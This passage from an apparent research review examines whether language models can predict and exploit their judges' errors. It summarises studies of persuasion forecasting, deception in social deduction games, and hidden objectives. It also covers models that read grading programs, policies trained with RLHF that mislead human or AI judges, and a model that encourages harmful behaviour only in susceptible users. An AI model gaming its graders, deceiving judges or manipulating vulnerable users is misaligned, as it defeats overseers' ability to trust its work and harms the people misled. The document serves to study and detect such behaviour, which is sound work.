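Some of model B's advantage might come from knowing which claims people find plausible, regardless of the message. To test whether a model can tell which message will work, the developer can ask it to draft two messages about the same claim and forecast the effect of each, then send one at random. If the target is a language model, the developer can instead send both messages, each to a separate copy of the conversation, and repeat this several times.

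Asking for a forecast may also change what the model writes, since having to predict the target's reaction may lead it to plan for that reaction. The developer can check this by asking for forecasts in only half the conversations. If the model is more persuasive in that half, asking has changed the behaviour the test was meant to observe. Repeatedly asking the target for its belief might also shift that belief, so some conversations should include the same belief questions but no persuasion, like the non-political chats in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

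### Separating true claims from false ones

A judge who is persuaded of something true hasn't made an error, and a high success rate at this kind of persuasion is usually welcome. A test that mixes true and false claims can give a model credit for the wrong ability. Suppose a model argues for 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and the judge accepts 90 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones. A model that predicts "accept" for every true claim and "reject" for every false one is right 160 times out of 200 (80%) but predicts none of the judge's 40 errors.

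The developer should therefore score forecasts on false claims separately, but still needs the true claims for comparison. If the target accepts true and false claims equally often, it is responding to the persuasion rather than the evidence. A model that forecasts well on both may have a good general sense of what convinces this target. If it forecasts well only on true claims, it may be relying on the target's ability to recognise good evidence, which is much less useful for deceiving the target.

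The two kinds of claim should be as similar as possible. Otherwise a model could predict the target's response from the topic, or from how plausible the claim was before anyone argued for it. The developer could use questions with two plausible answers and randomly assign the model to argue for the right or the wrong one. For the baselines, the developer should record the target's starting belief, the length of each message and the number of checkable claims in it.

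### Predicting what will change a person's mind

Models seem poor at predicting which arguments will persuade a stranger. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changes their view. Each pair contained two replies to the same post, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight language models, shown one reply at a time, first played the part of the poster and judged whether the reply had changed "their" view.

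The models agreed only slightly with the real posters, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested. Because half of the replies had succeeded, GPT-5.5's kappa means it was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models and people both responded to longer replies and to links. But people were more likely to be persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility.

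A model playing the poster may report its own reaction instead of forecasting the poster's. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether each reply would change the poster's view, which is closer to an error-prediction test. As observers, all eight models predicted too few changes of mind. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting most of the unsuccessful replies to missing about three-quarters of the successful ones, and its overall error rate hardly changed.

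A model that says "no" too often may still rank the replies correctly, and in the observer version the models' responses to most features of the text moved closer to people's. Probabilities would have been more informative than yes-or-no answers, because the developer could use them to compute an AUC. With the matched pairs, the developer could also show the model both replies to a post and ask which one changed the poster's mind.

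The study is good evidence against assuming that a capable model can already identify what persuades people. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model can predict one particular judge. The replies were addressed to many different people, and the models were given only those people's posts, with no past verdicts to learn from. A policy in training, by contrast, may receive thousands of scores from the same judge, whose instructions stay constant. Some labels were also systematically wrong, because a reply counted as unsuccessful if it changed the poster's mind only after further discussion. None of the replies came with a ground truth, so a persuasive reply could have corrected a mistake or caused one.

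The result may even be the opposite for language-model judges. Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. A policy might therefore predict a language-model judge fairly well from the start, just by reacting to arguments in the same way.

Training on past outcomes can also improve predictions a great deal. *Change My View?* (2026) cites earlier work in which small models outperformed much larger ones after being tuned to forecast how conversations would end. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) had language models rate arguments for qualities such as interest and shareability, then trained a standard statistical model on the ratings to predict persuasion on the same Reddit forum. It reports that this approach is promising, which suggests that models may detect features of persuasive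 arguments even if they use them poorly when asked directly for a prediction.

*The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* compared ways of predicting how strongly a language model would hold a belief after being given an argument. A small Llama model had an average error of 1.290, which dropped to 0.891 after fine-tuning. A support vector machine, a much older statistical method, had an average error of 0.632, so the pattern in the target model's reactions was fairly easy to learn.

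### Deceiving and winning

In social deduction games, unlike in most persuasion studies, there is a definite truth for the players to be wrong about. In *Among Us*, a few "impostors" try to kill the other players, called crewmates, without being identified. The players meet to discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. If a crewmate thinks an impostor is innocent, anyone with access to the game's records can verify the error.

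Winning is a poor measure of deception. An impostor can win by hiding until time runs out or by killing efficiently, without telling a convincing lie. *Among Us* (2025) introduced "Deception Elo", a chess-style rating for impostors, and a summary of the paper suggests that frontier models win more because they are better at deceiving, not at detecting deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) found less benefit from deception. Over 1,100 games, impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They did this more under social pressure, but it rarely improved their chances of winning.

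Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured deception more directly with a version of the game called AmongUs-X. Before and after each meeting, every living player gives the probability that each of the others is an impostor. An impostor's *deceptive efficacy* is the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion of that impostor,

ΔS = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after).

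If three crewmates suspect an impostor at 60%, 50% and 40% before a meeting and at 30%, 40% and 50% afterwards, ΔS is 10 percentage points.

The benchmark covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games. When different models played one another, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with how accurately it identified impostors (0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with deceptive efficacy (0.22), and more strongly with a measure that combined survival and progress towards the impostor's goals (0.47). When each model played against copies of itself, average deceptive efficacy was negative for all 21, meaning that crewmates typically became more suspicious of the impostors after a meeting. Larger open-weight models were better at detecting impostors but not at deceiving crewmates.

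This is a serious problem for any claim about deception that rests on win rates. But the impostors' lies may still have had an effect when ΔS is negative, because a meeting also brings out evidence from other players. Suppose suspicion of an impostor would have risen from 30% to 80% had the impostor stayed silent, but a good lie keeps it to 50%. The lie has worked very well, keeping suspicion 30 points lower, yet ΔS is still −20 points. Measuring the effect of the lie itself would require replaying the meeting without it.

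The game also gave the impostors considerable help. After a kill, the software chose a plausible alibi and offered the impostor three lies based on the map and the players' positions. Another component rejected statements that gave the impostor away and asked for new ones. With that filter on, 55% of impostors' statements in meetings contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 18% without it. This help makes games easier to compare, but the benchmark then tests whether models can choose and defend a lie much more than whether they can invent one.

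None of the eight measures in AmongUs-X scores how well an impostor predicts what the others will believe. Adding one would be straightforward, because the game already records the crewmates' beliefs. After drafting a statement, the impostor would predict how suspicious each crewmate will be at the end of the meeting. An impostor that wins by hiding might have a low ΔS and poor forecasts, while one that lies effectively by luck or habit would have a high ΔS but still forecast poorly. Accurate forecasts, including of which crewmates will believe the lie, matter most for an early warning, even if the impostor doesn't win often.

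### Labelling deception and scoring forecasts

To evaluate a method for detecting deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are lacking for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some other outcome. The label depends on what the system believes and what it is trying to do, and both are hard to establish for a language model.

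They compare a dog with a poker player. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent is likely to think, and would play differently against someone who never folds. To tell which of these a model resembles, researchers have to change what it believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

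Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The reward favoured applicants from certain countries, and the model learned to describe other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. The summaries alone cannot show whether the model planned to conceal the reason or simply acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly.

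Prompts can also make deception hard to label. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions, and a model given false facts may come to believe them and repeat them honestly. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) checked the DeceptionBench benchmark in *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in this area. They found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the necessary ground truth, although its creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human labels. Incentives don't provide reliable labels either. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put copies of GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation without mentioning deception or strategy. Agents whose goals were fully aligned deceived one another in 28.65% of messages, compared with 21.65% for competing agents.

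A forecast-based test avoids much of this problem because the developer scores it using the truth of the claim, the model's forecast and the target's verdict, without needing to label the model's intentions. A model that accurately predicts a judge's errors while playing a liar has still shown that it can predict them. The developer could test the loan model in the same way, by asking it which summaries the monitor would flag. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, a forecast score supports a claim about behaviour, while the claim that the model misled its judge *because* of the forecast is causal and would need different evidence.

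To find out whether the model foresaw an *error*, the developer again needs to know what the model believed, because a prompt may have convinced it that the false claim is true. Telling the model the truth avoids this problem. Asking for its own verdict instead relies on the model's report of what it believes, a kind of evidence that Smith and colleagues consider difficult to interpret.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A model is unlikely to forecast a judge's errors accurately by chance over hundreds of messages, so a high score is good evidence of ability once the developer has ruled out simpler explanations. But a model could get a low score either because it can't predict the judge or because it is hiding that it can. Telling these apart requires a claim about what the model is trying to do, so the objection still applies to a forecast-based test when the developer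 wants to use a low score as reassurance.

Smith and colleagues' poker example also suggests a way to test whether a model uses its forecasts. The developer could tell the model in one set of conversations that the judge checks every citation but rarely checks arithmetic, and tell it the reverse in a second set. A model that understands the difference should change its forecasts. If its false arguments also change, with bad sums in the first set and invented citations in the second, that is evidence that it chooses its arguments based on what it expects the judge to miss.

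## Whether models that know a judge's errors exploit them

Describing the judge in the prompt is the easiest way to see whether a model's answers depend on its beliefs about the judge, but a capable model may suspect a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that read about a grader's preference in the prompt, decided it was a trap and sided with someone else.

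Two research groups therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning to change models' beliefs about the judge. They fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers, all written as if some claim about the judge were true. The model then held that belief without any reminder in the prompt.

### Teaching a model its judge's errors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used such documents to teach an Anthropic model that reward models make 52 particular errors, all of them fictional. According to the documents, for example, reward models overrate recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and underrate answers that advise seeing a doctor.

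The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, first with demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. The reward came from a simulated reward model that actually had those 47 errors. It neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting the other five, and the researchers removed every demonstration in which one of those five could have come up.

For each error, the researchers measured how often the model exploited it when it had the opportunity, such as the share of its recipes that contained chocolate. When the model had trained only on the documents, this rate was about the same as for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary Anthropic model. Once training on the 47 errors began, the rate rose substantially for those errors and also for the five that earned no reward. The model also exploited errors it had only just read about in the prompt. In one example, one of several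 news articles in the prompt reported that reward models like blocks of code. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block.

Knowing the errors didn't by itself lead the model to exploit them, but once it had learned to exploit some, it also exploited others it knew about. Trial and error can't explain the last five, because training never rewarded the model for exploiting them. This is the best evidence that knowledge of a judge's errors can matter before training rewards their use. A developer who watched only for errors that were earning reward would have had no warning about those five.

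The experiment made exploitation unusually likely, though, because the documents stated the judge's errors outright and the demonstrations showed the model how to use them. In ordinary training, a model would have to work out the errors for itself, and nobody would deliberately teach it to exploit them. The experiment also covered only five errors, which is a small sample.

Marks and colleagues also trained the model to hide what it was doing, then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective through the documents about reward models. The fourth could only query the model and didn't find it. One of the 47 errors was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to being influenced by such errors. If a real judge had this bias, training could teach a model to do badly on an error-prediction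 test even though it could still predict the judge just as well.

### Opposite beliefs about the same judge

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI study *reward-seeking*, their term for how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader (the judge) rewards. They first tried changing only the model's beliefs about the grader. This didn't work, because a model that learns that the grader likes some coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake.

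They then set the grader against a second party, such as the developer. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers some feature f and the developer prefers the opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers with feature f, the measure is

R(grader prefers f, developer prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, developer prefers f).

A model that always follows the grader scores 100 percentage points, one that ignores both parties scores zero, and one that always follows the developer scores −100.

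In most of the experiments, f was a harmless choice of coding style, such as which of two ways to build a list in Python. In another, the model had to choose between honesty and finishing a task, because it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

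| Model | What the beliefs were about | Gap in the grader's favour |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early checkpoint | Breaking a promise to finish a task | 16 points (40% against 24%) |
| o3, late checkpoint | Breaking a promise to finish a task | 78 points (87% against 9%) |
| gpt-oss-120b, unmodified | Python style | 33 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to reward-hack | Python style | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, unmodified | Python style | 2 points |
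| Kimi K2.5, trained to reward-hack | Python style | 15 points |

The figures for Python style are averages over three opponents: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make the late o3 checkpoint less honest. It broke its promise 87% of the time afterward, but it had done so about as often before it saw any documents. Almost all of the gap comes from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty, which then mostly kept its promise. The gap still shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, much more than the early checkpoint's did.

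On coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour also grew over four checkpoints of the same run, while gaps between other pairs of parties changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. All of these results come from a single training run.

The two models trained to reward-hack came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had learned to pass coding tests by changing the tests. Their sensitivity to the grader increased after they learned this exploit, whereas an early warning would have to appear beforehand. Using beliefs about the judge may therefore be partly a result of successful exploitation. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a model can learn one narrow trick without considering its grader, and that a model that is highly sensitive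 to its grader can still do honest work.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared on average to favor the grader slightly over the user. A small gap is also hard to interpret because models often failed to recall the implanted beliefs on more complex tasks.

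Højmark and colleagues' method measures models' disposition, not their ability to predict a judge's errors. The models were told what the grader wanted, and a preference for one Python style over another isn't an error. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap during training might warn of emerging reward hacking, but acknowledge that nobody has yet validated this.

### Noticing a grader and planning around it

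Researchers can also look for signs that a model is already reasoning about its grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, distinguishes two kinds of grader awareness. A model with *nominal* awareness only registers that something will grade its work, while one with *exploitative* awareness considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

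Most of this awareness never appeared in the model's written reasoning, so Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. For each transcript from training on coding tasks, Anthropic generated descriptions at 50 random points in the model's text. Claude then judged whether the transcript showed awareness of a grader and, if so, what kind of grader. Anthropic cautions that the tool can produce false descriptions, but a second method based on the model's internal activity gave broadly consistent results.

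Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in training environments that Anthropic had classified as high-risk for grader exploitation. Both exploitative and nominal awareness became more common in those environments during training, and nominal awareness increased more. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer transcripts. These results come from a different version of the model, and Anthropic warns that the released version might behave quite differently.

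The researchers then weakened the internal signals associated with grader awareness. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. So its awareness of a grader affected its behaviour, although the effects Anthropic found were mainly on presentation. According to Højmark and colleagues, weakening these signals also lowered the model's reward in training.

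Even a model that shows exploitative awareness may not have predicted an error. It may consider how the grader will read its work and predict the verdict wrongly, or correctly predict that the grader will approve good work. To test whether the two are related, a developer could ask the same checkpoints to predict the grader's verdicts on finished answers and check whether accuracy rises with exploitative awareness.

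Some models also look for information about the judge. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. In the Højmark team's own evaluations, the o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples. Such a model could do badly on an error-prediction test that gives it nothing to investigate, and still find out what it needs to exploit the judge once it starts a task.

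### Misled judges without evident prediction

In other cases, a policy learned to mislead judges although nothing suggests that it could predict them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known example with human judges. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

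After training, people accepted more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more accurate. Among reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a different reward model, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

The human evaluators had never scored the models during training. A reward model fitted to other people's judgments scored the reading model. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest of a set of tests, which the researchers chose because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. The models learned to produce work that got past the reward model or the tests, and much of it got past the evaluators too. They could do this without any information about the evaluators.

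Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had detected flawed programs with an AUC of 0.993 in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on the models in this study. These models may have had no internal representation of misleading anyone, or they may have represented it in a form the probe had not been trained to detect, so the result doesn't settle whether they could have predicted people's mistakes.

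The human judges had little time and no answer key, but later work shows that a judge with an answer key can also go wrong. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident during an unrelated project with 16 training runs, which used four models and four mixtures of rewards. In one run, a small model, Qwen3-4B, was training to answer factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted roughly 5% of the model's answers to SimpleQA, a set of questions that wasn't used in training. Over the next few hundred steps, the acceptance rate rose to about 95%.

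The model hadn't learned the correct answers. At the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of its responses to a fixed set of 150 questions. The post doesn't explain why this is so far below 95%. Only 6.7% of all the responses contained the correct answer, and 85% of the accepted ones lacked it. When Su repeated the judging five times, at least 95% of the responses got the same verdict every time, so the errors were stable, and a model could in principle predict them.

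The model had changed the format of its answers, which were now longer and more heavily structured. Su asked GPT-4o to rewrite other models' answers in a more structured format without changing the content, and the judge then accepted 7 to 13 percentage points more of them. Su doesn't report how many of the rewritten answers contained the correct answer, so some of this increase may have come from GPT-4o correcting answers as it rewrote them.

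The model could easily have found this exploit by trial and error. On the questions used in training, up to 22% of answers in the other runs already had headings, so the judge had plenty of structured text to reward. However, three other models trained with the same reward never developed the habit, so a common pattern and a weak judge weren't enough to guarantee exploitation. Su later gave the judge much shorter instructions and did not see the problem again in many further runs.

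*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having the judge reason before it gives a score reduces exploitation. The study treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model, as ground truth and trained smaller judges to imitate them. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar extent.

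Policies trained against the judges that scored immediately got increasingly high scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b started to fall. Policies trained against the reasoning judges also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies were declining requests, inventing justifications and praising their own decision to decline. The answers also fooled GPT-4.1. On a public creative writing benchmark, it preferred the answers of one such policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

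The policy had never received a verdict from GPT-4.1, and it answered without reasoning first. It had learned what worked on one small judge, and two larger judges had the same weakness. Checking the policy with GPT-4.1 as a second judge would therefore not have exposed the problem. The small judge may have picked up the weakness from gpt-oss-120b, since it had learned to imitate that model's reasoning as well as its scores.

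This result also counts against the idea that only a model that can predict its judge will find an elaborate exploit. The policy was a fairly small model, yet its strategy had several parts that supported one another. Each part may have raised the score a little by itself, so training could have assembled the strategy gradually.

### Choosing whom to mislead

A policy that misleads some judges but is honest with others looks much more like it is predicting them. In the clearest example, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs. Only susceptible users rewarded the model for encouraging them. Each conversation included some background about the user's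 character.

When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give the rest appropriate advice. As in the ten-item example, the model had to tell the two groups of users apart to gain anything, because encouraging every user would have worked only 2% of the time.

Exploitation this selective is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no differently on public tests of flattery and toxic language than it had before training. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, filtering stopped it from claiming the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding a filter in effect creates a new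 judge, so a developer would need to repeat the error-prediction test on the original judge and the filter together.

However, selecting targets doesn't prove that the model could predict its judges before training. The starting model behaved well almost everywhere in these settings, and the training method relied on random sampling to find better-rewarded answers. If encouragement earned reward only when a user's background contained certain cues, training could teach the model to respond to those cues with encouragement, even if it never predicted the user's reaction.

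Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason in private before it replied. In this reasoning, the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated an openly harmful motive. A monitor looking for plans to win approval would probably have missed most of these cases. When the researchers confronted the model about treating users differently, it sometimes ended the conversation and sometimes admitted to tailoring its replies. This suggests a model can partly report what it has learned about its judges, though the researchers looked only at examples and didn't measure how often this happened.

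A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. An error-prediction test for such a model should have it predict the errors of the annotator pool, not those of a named person. The exception is when annotators talk with the model themselves, because the conversation can reveal who they are and what they will accept.

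### Which exploits the test could precede

An error-prediction test is most likely to give a warning when a model knows about an error but hasn't started to exploit it. Marks and colleagues' model was in this position after reading the documents, and could presumably have told a developer which recipes a reward model would overrate. But its answers would have been just as good weeks before exploitation began as the day before. Exploitation began when the model became more inclined to use its knowledge, so the test could have shown which errors the model might exploit, but not when it would start. A measure of disposition such as Højmark and colleagues' might help predict the timing.

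Exploits that depend on choosing the right target are also good candidates, if the relevant cues are visible before training. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a developer could have shown the starting model each user's background and asked whether that user would reward encouragement. The model might have done well, since Llama 3 8B was both the policy and the simulator of users' ratings in that setting. The developer would have to check precision as well as AUC, because susceptible users were so rare. A model that flags 40 of 1,000 users, including all 20 who are susceptible, has an AUC of 0.99, but half of its flags are wrong.

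When an exploit consists of a common style, the test might give a warning, but it couldn't predict which training runs will end in exploitation. Su's four runs with Qwen3-4B all began from the same model, so a test before training would have given them all the same score, yet only one went on to exploit the judge. To tell the runs apart, evaluators would have to repeat the test during training, and then it might detect the change only as exploitation took hold.

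Su's rewritten answers could be used to test this in a small experiment. The starting model could be shown each original answer with its structured version, which has the same content, and asked which one GPT-4o will accept. Rewriting the untrained model's answers raised acceptance on SimpleQA by 12 percentage points, so about 500 questions should give 60 or more pairs with different verdicts. If the starting model can pick the accepted version in these pairs, it could predict the judge's error before training rewarded exploiting it. If it can't, but a checkpoint from the run that went wrong can, the model gained this ability during training, and testing the checkpoints in order would show whether it did so before it began exploiting the error.

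The test is least likely to help with strategies that develop through small gains during training, as may have happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Before training, the model may never have produced anything like the final strategy, and a developer can't ask about an exploit that nobody has thought of. General questions about the judge might still reveal some of the weaknesses involved, such as a tendency to accept an answer's claims about its own quality. For models that investigate their graders, the developer should provide the same files and tools during the test as in training, and ask for predictions before and after the model can examine them.

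## Which measurements forecast exploitation before training

An error-prediction test takes a lot of work to build, so it has to forecast exploitation better than easier measurements do. Three of these don't require asking the policy anything: how often the judge errs, how often the policy already produces outputs that exploit those errors, and how far apart the policy and judge are in capability. Recent studies have tried all three, but to forecast different outcomes. Some predict how thoroughly a policy will end up fooling its judge, and others predict which weakness it will exploit first or when exploitation will take over. A measurement that predicts one of these outcomes well can be useless for predicting another.

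### The judge's accuracy

Wang asked whether the judge itself, or the gap between judge and policy, determines how fast and how far exploitation goes. The two policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and initially solved 33% and 61% of a held-out set of school mathematics problems. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters scored their solutions without seeing the right answers. The study covers twelve of the sixteen possible policy–judge pairs, with two to four training runs each.

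For each pair, Wang set an acceptance threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's right answers before training, then kept it constant. If the judge's false-positive rate was FPR₀ at the start and is now FPR, the fooled fraction is

h = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀).

The value h is 0 if the judge's false-positive rate hasn't changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. For example, when the smaller policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 47%, giving an h of about 0.37. Against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate rose from 45% to 99%, giving an h of about 0.98.

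Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the average of h over steps 101 to 150. Across the twelve pairs, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, measured before training, for separating right answers from wrong ones. Policies therefore tended to exploit more accurate judges less deeply. The 95% interval is −0.94 to −0.14, which is too narrow because the calculation assumes the pairs are independent, although many share a judge or a policy.

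Within each model family, the larger judge held up better, but size was a poor predictor across families. Against the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). The Llama and OLMo judges had started with almost the same false-positive rates, 28% and 27%, so a developer looking only at those rates would have expected them to do about equally well.

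In a control experiment, Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead of answers the judges accepted, and its accuracy on new problems rose by 5.4 percentage points. The policy and the training method alone therefore don't explain its lack of progress under the judges. The smaller policy made no detectable progress under either reward.

### The capability gap

The rival account is that exploitation depends on how the judge's ability compares with the policy's. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe exploitation of AI judges as worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook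 it. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. By 30% of the way through training, the policy was impersonating the judge, or an imaginary critic, in about 90% of its solutions.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, and exploitation came faster. This result fits the gap account and Wang's alternative equally well, because the policy was the same in both conditions, so weakening the judge also widened the gap.

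Kenton and colleagues' main result shows that the capability gap between policy and judge doesn't by itself determine how long the judge stays reliable. They trained the same policy to also act as a critic that argues against each solution, and let the judge read the critique before deciding. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. The policy and judge were the same two models as before, so the initial capability gap was the same. Some of the delay may have come from slower training, because the researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Either way, a forecast based on the gap alone would have missed the difference.

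*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) expresses the gap account mathematically. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. Each has an Elo rating for that game, and, as in chess, the difference between the ratings determines the probability of winning. Each rating rises linearly with the model's general capability between two plateaus, one where the model is too weak to do the task and one where extra capability no longer helps. The paper applies this to a chain of oversight in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model in the next step. At a gap of 400 points in general Elo, the estimated chance that oversight succeeds is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame. The chances fall further when the overseen system is stronger.

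Even in a model built around the gap, the same gap gives very different odds in different tasks. The model also describes who wins a game, not how a policy changes over hundreds of updates when its judge's mistakes earn reward.

Wang tested the gap account more directly with two comparisons in which the case with the larger gap had the less accurate judge. The gap is logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A larger gap means the judge is further ahead of the policy, so the gap account predicts later and shallower exploitation.

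| Comparison | Policy | Qwen judge | Gap | Judge's AUC | Step where h reaches 0.5 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the policy with the larger gap fooled its judge sooner and more deeply. In the first, the timing differed by a factor of 3.5. Wang had chosen both comparisons before any run with the 3-billion judge, which makes cherry-picking less of a worry. Labelling mistakes don't explain the result. In a check of 300 accepted answers labelled wrong, 17 were right, and 12 of those came from the 1.5-billion policy with the 7-billion judge. Correcting for them lowers that pair's depth to 0.37 and makes the contradiction slightly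 larger.

Two comparisons within one model family don't refute the gap account, though. Over all twelve pairs, the timing of exploitation had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the judge's AUC and 0.15 with the gap. Neither correlation is clearly different from zero, and twelve pairs are too few to tell whether the two differ from each other.

Kenton and colleagues are concerned with judges that are less capable than the policy, while nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy. The exception was a 0.6-billion-parameter judge used to train the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Its results showed no sign of an effect from the capability gap, but it solved about as many problems as the policy did and came from a different model family. The policy had also fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter judge almost completely, which left little room for the smaller judge to do worse. The gap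 could therefore still matter when a policy is much more capable than its judge.

### A predictor chosen in advance

Correlations calculated after the results are known can overstate how well a measurement predicts, so Wang also ran a blind test. Wang first used the original eight pairs to screen eight measurements that a developer could take before training. The best was the calibration slope, which describes how steeply an answer's chance of being right rises with the judge's score. Its rank correlation with depth was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC and 0.71 for the starting false-positive rate. Wang recorded the fitted formulas so that nobody could alter them later, then trained the smaller policy against three new judges, with four runs each.

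The calibration slope put two of the three judges in the wrong order, while AUC ordered all three correctly. AUC also had about half the average error in predicting depth (0.095 against 0.188). But a random predictor would order three judges correctly one time in six, so the test gives AUC very little support. It is more useful as a warning that a measurement chosen as the best of eight, on only eight pairs, can easily be outperformed on new judges.

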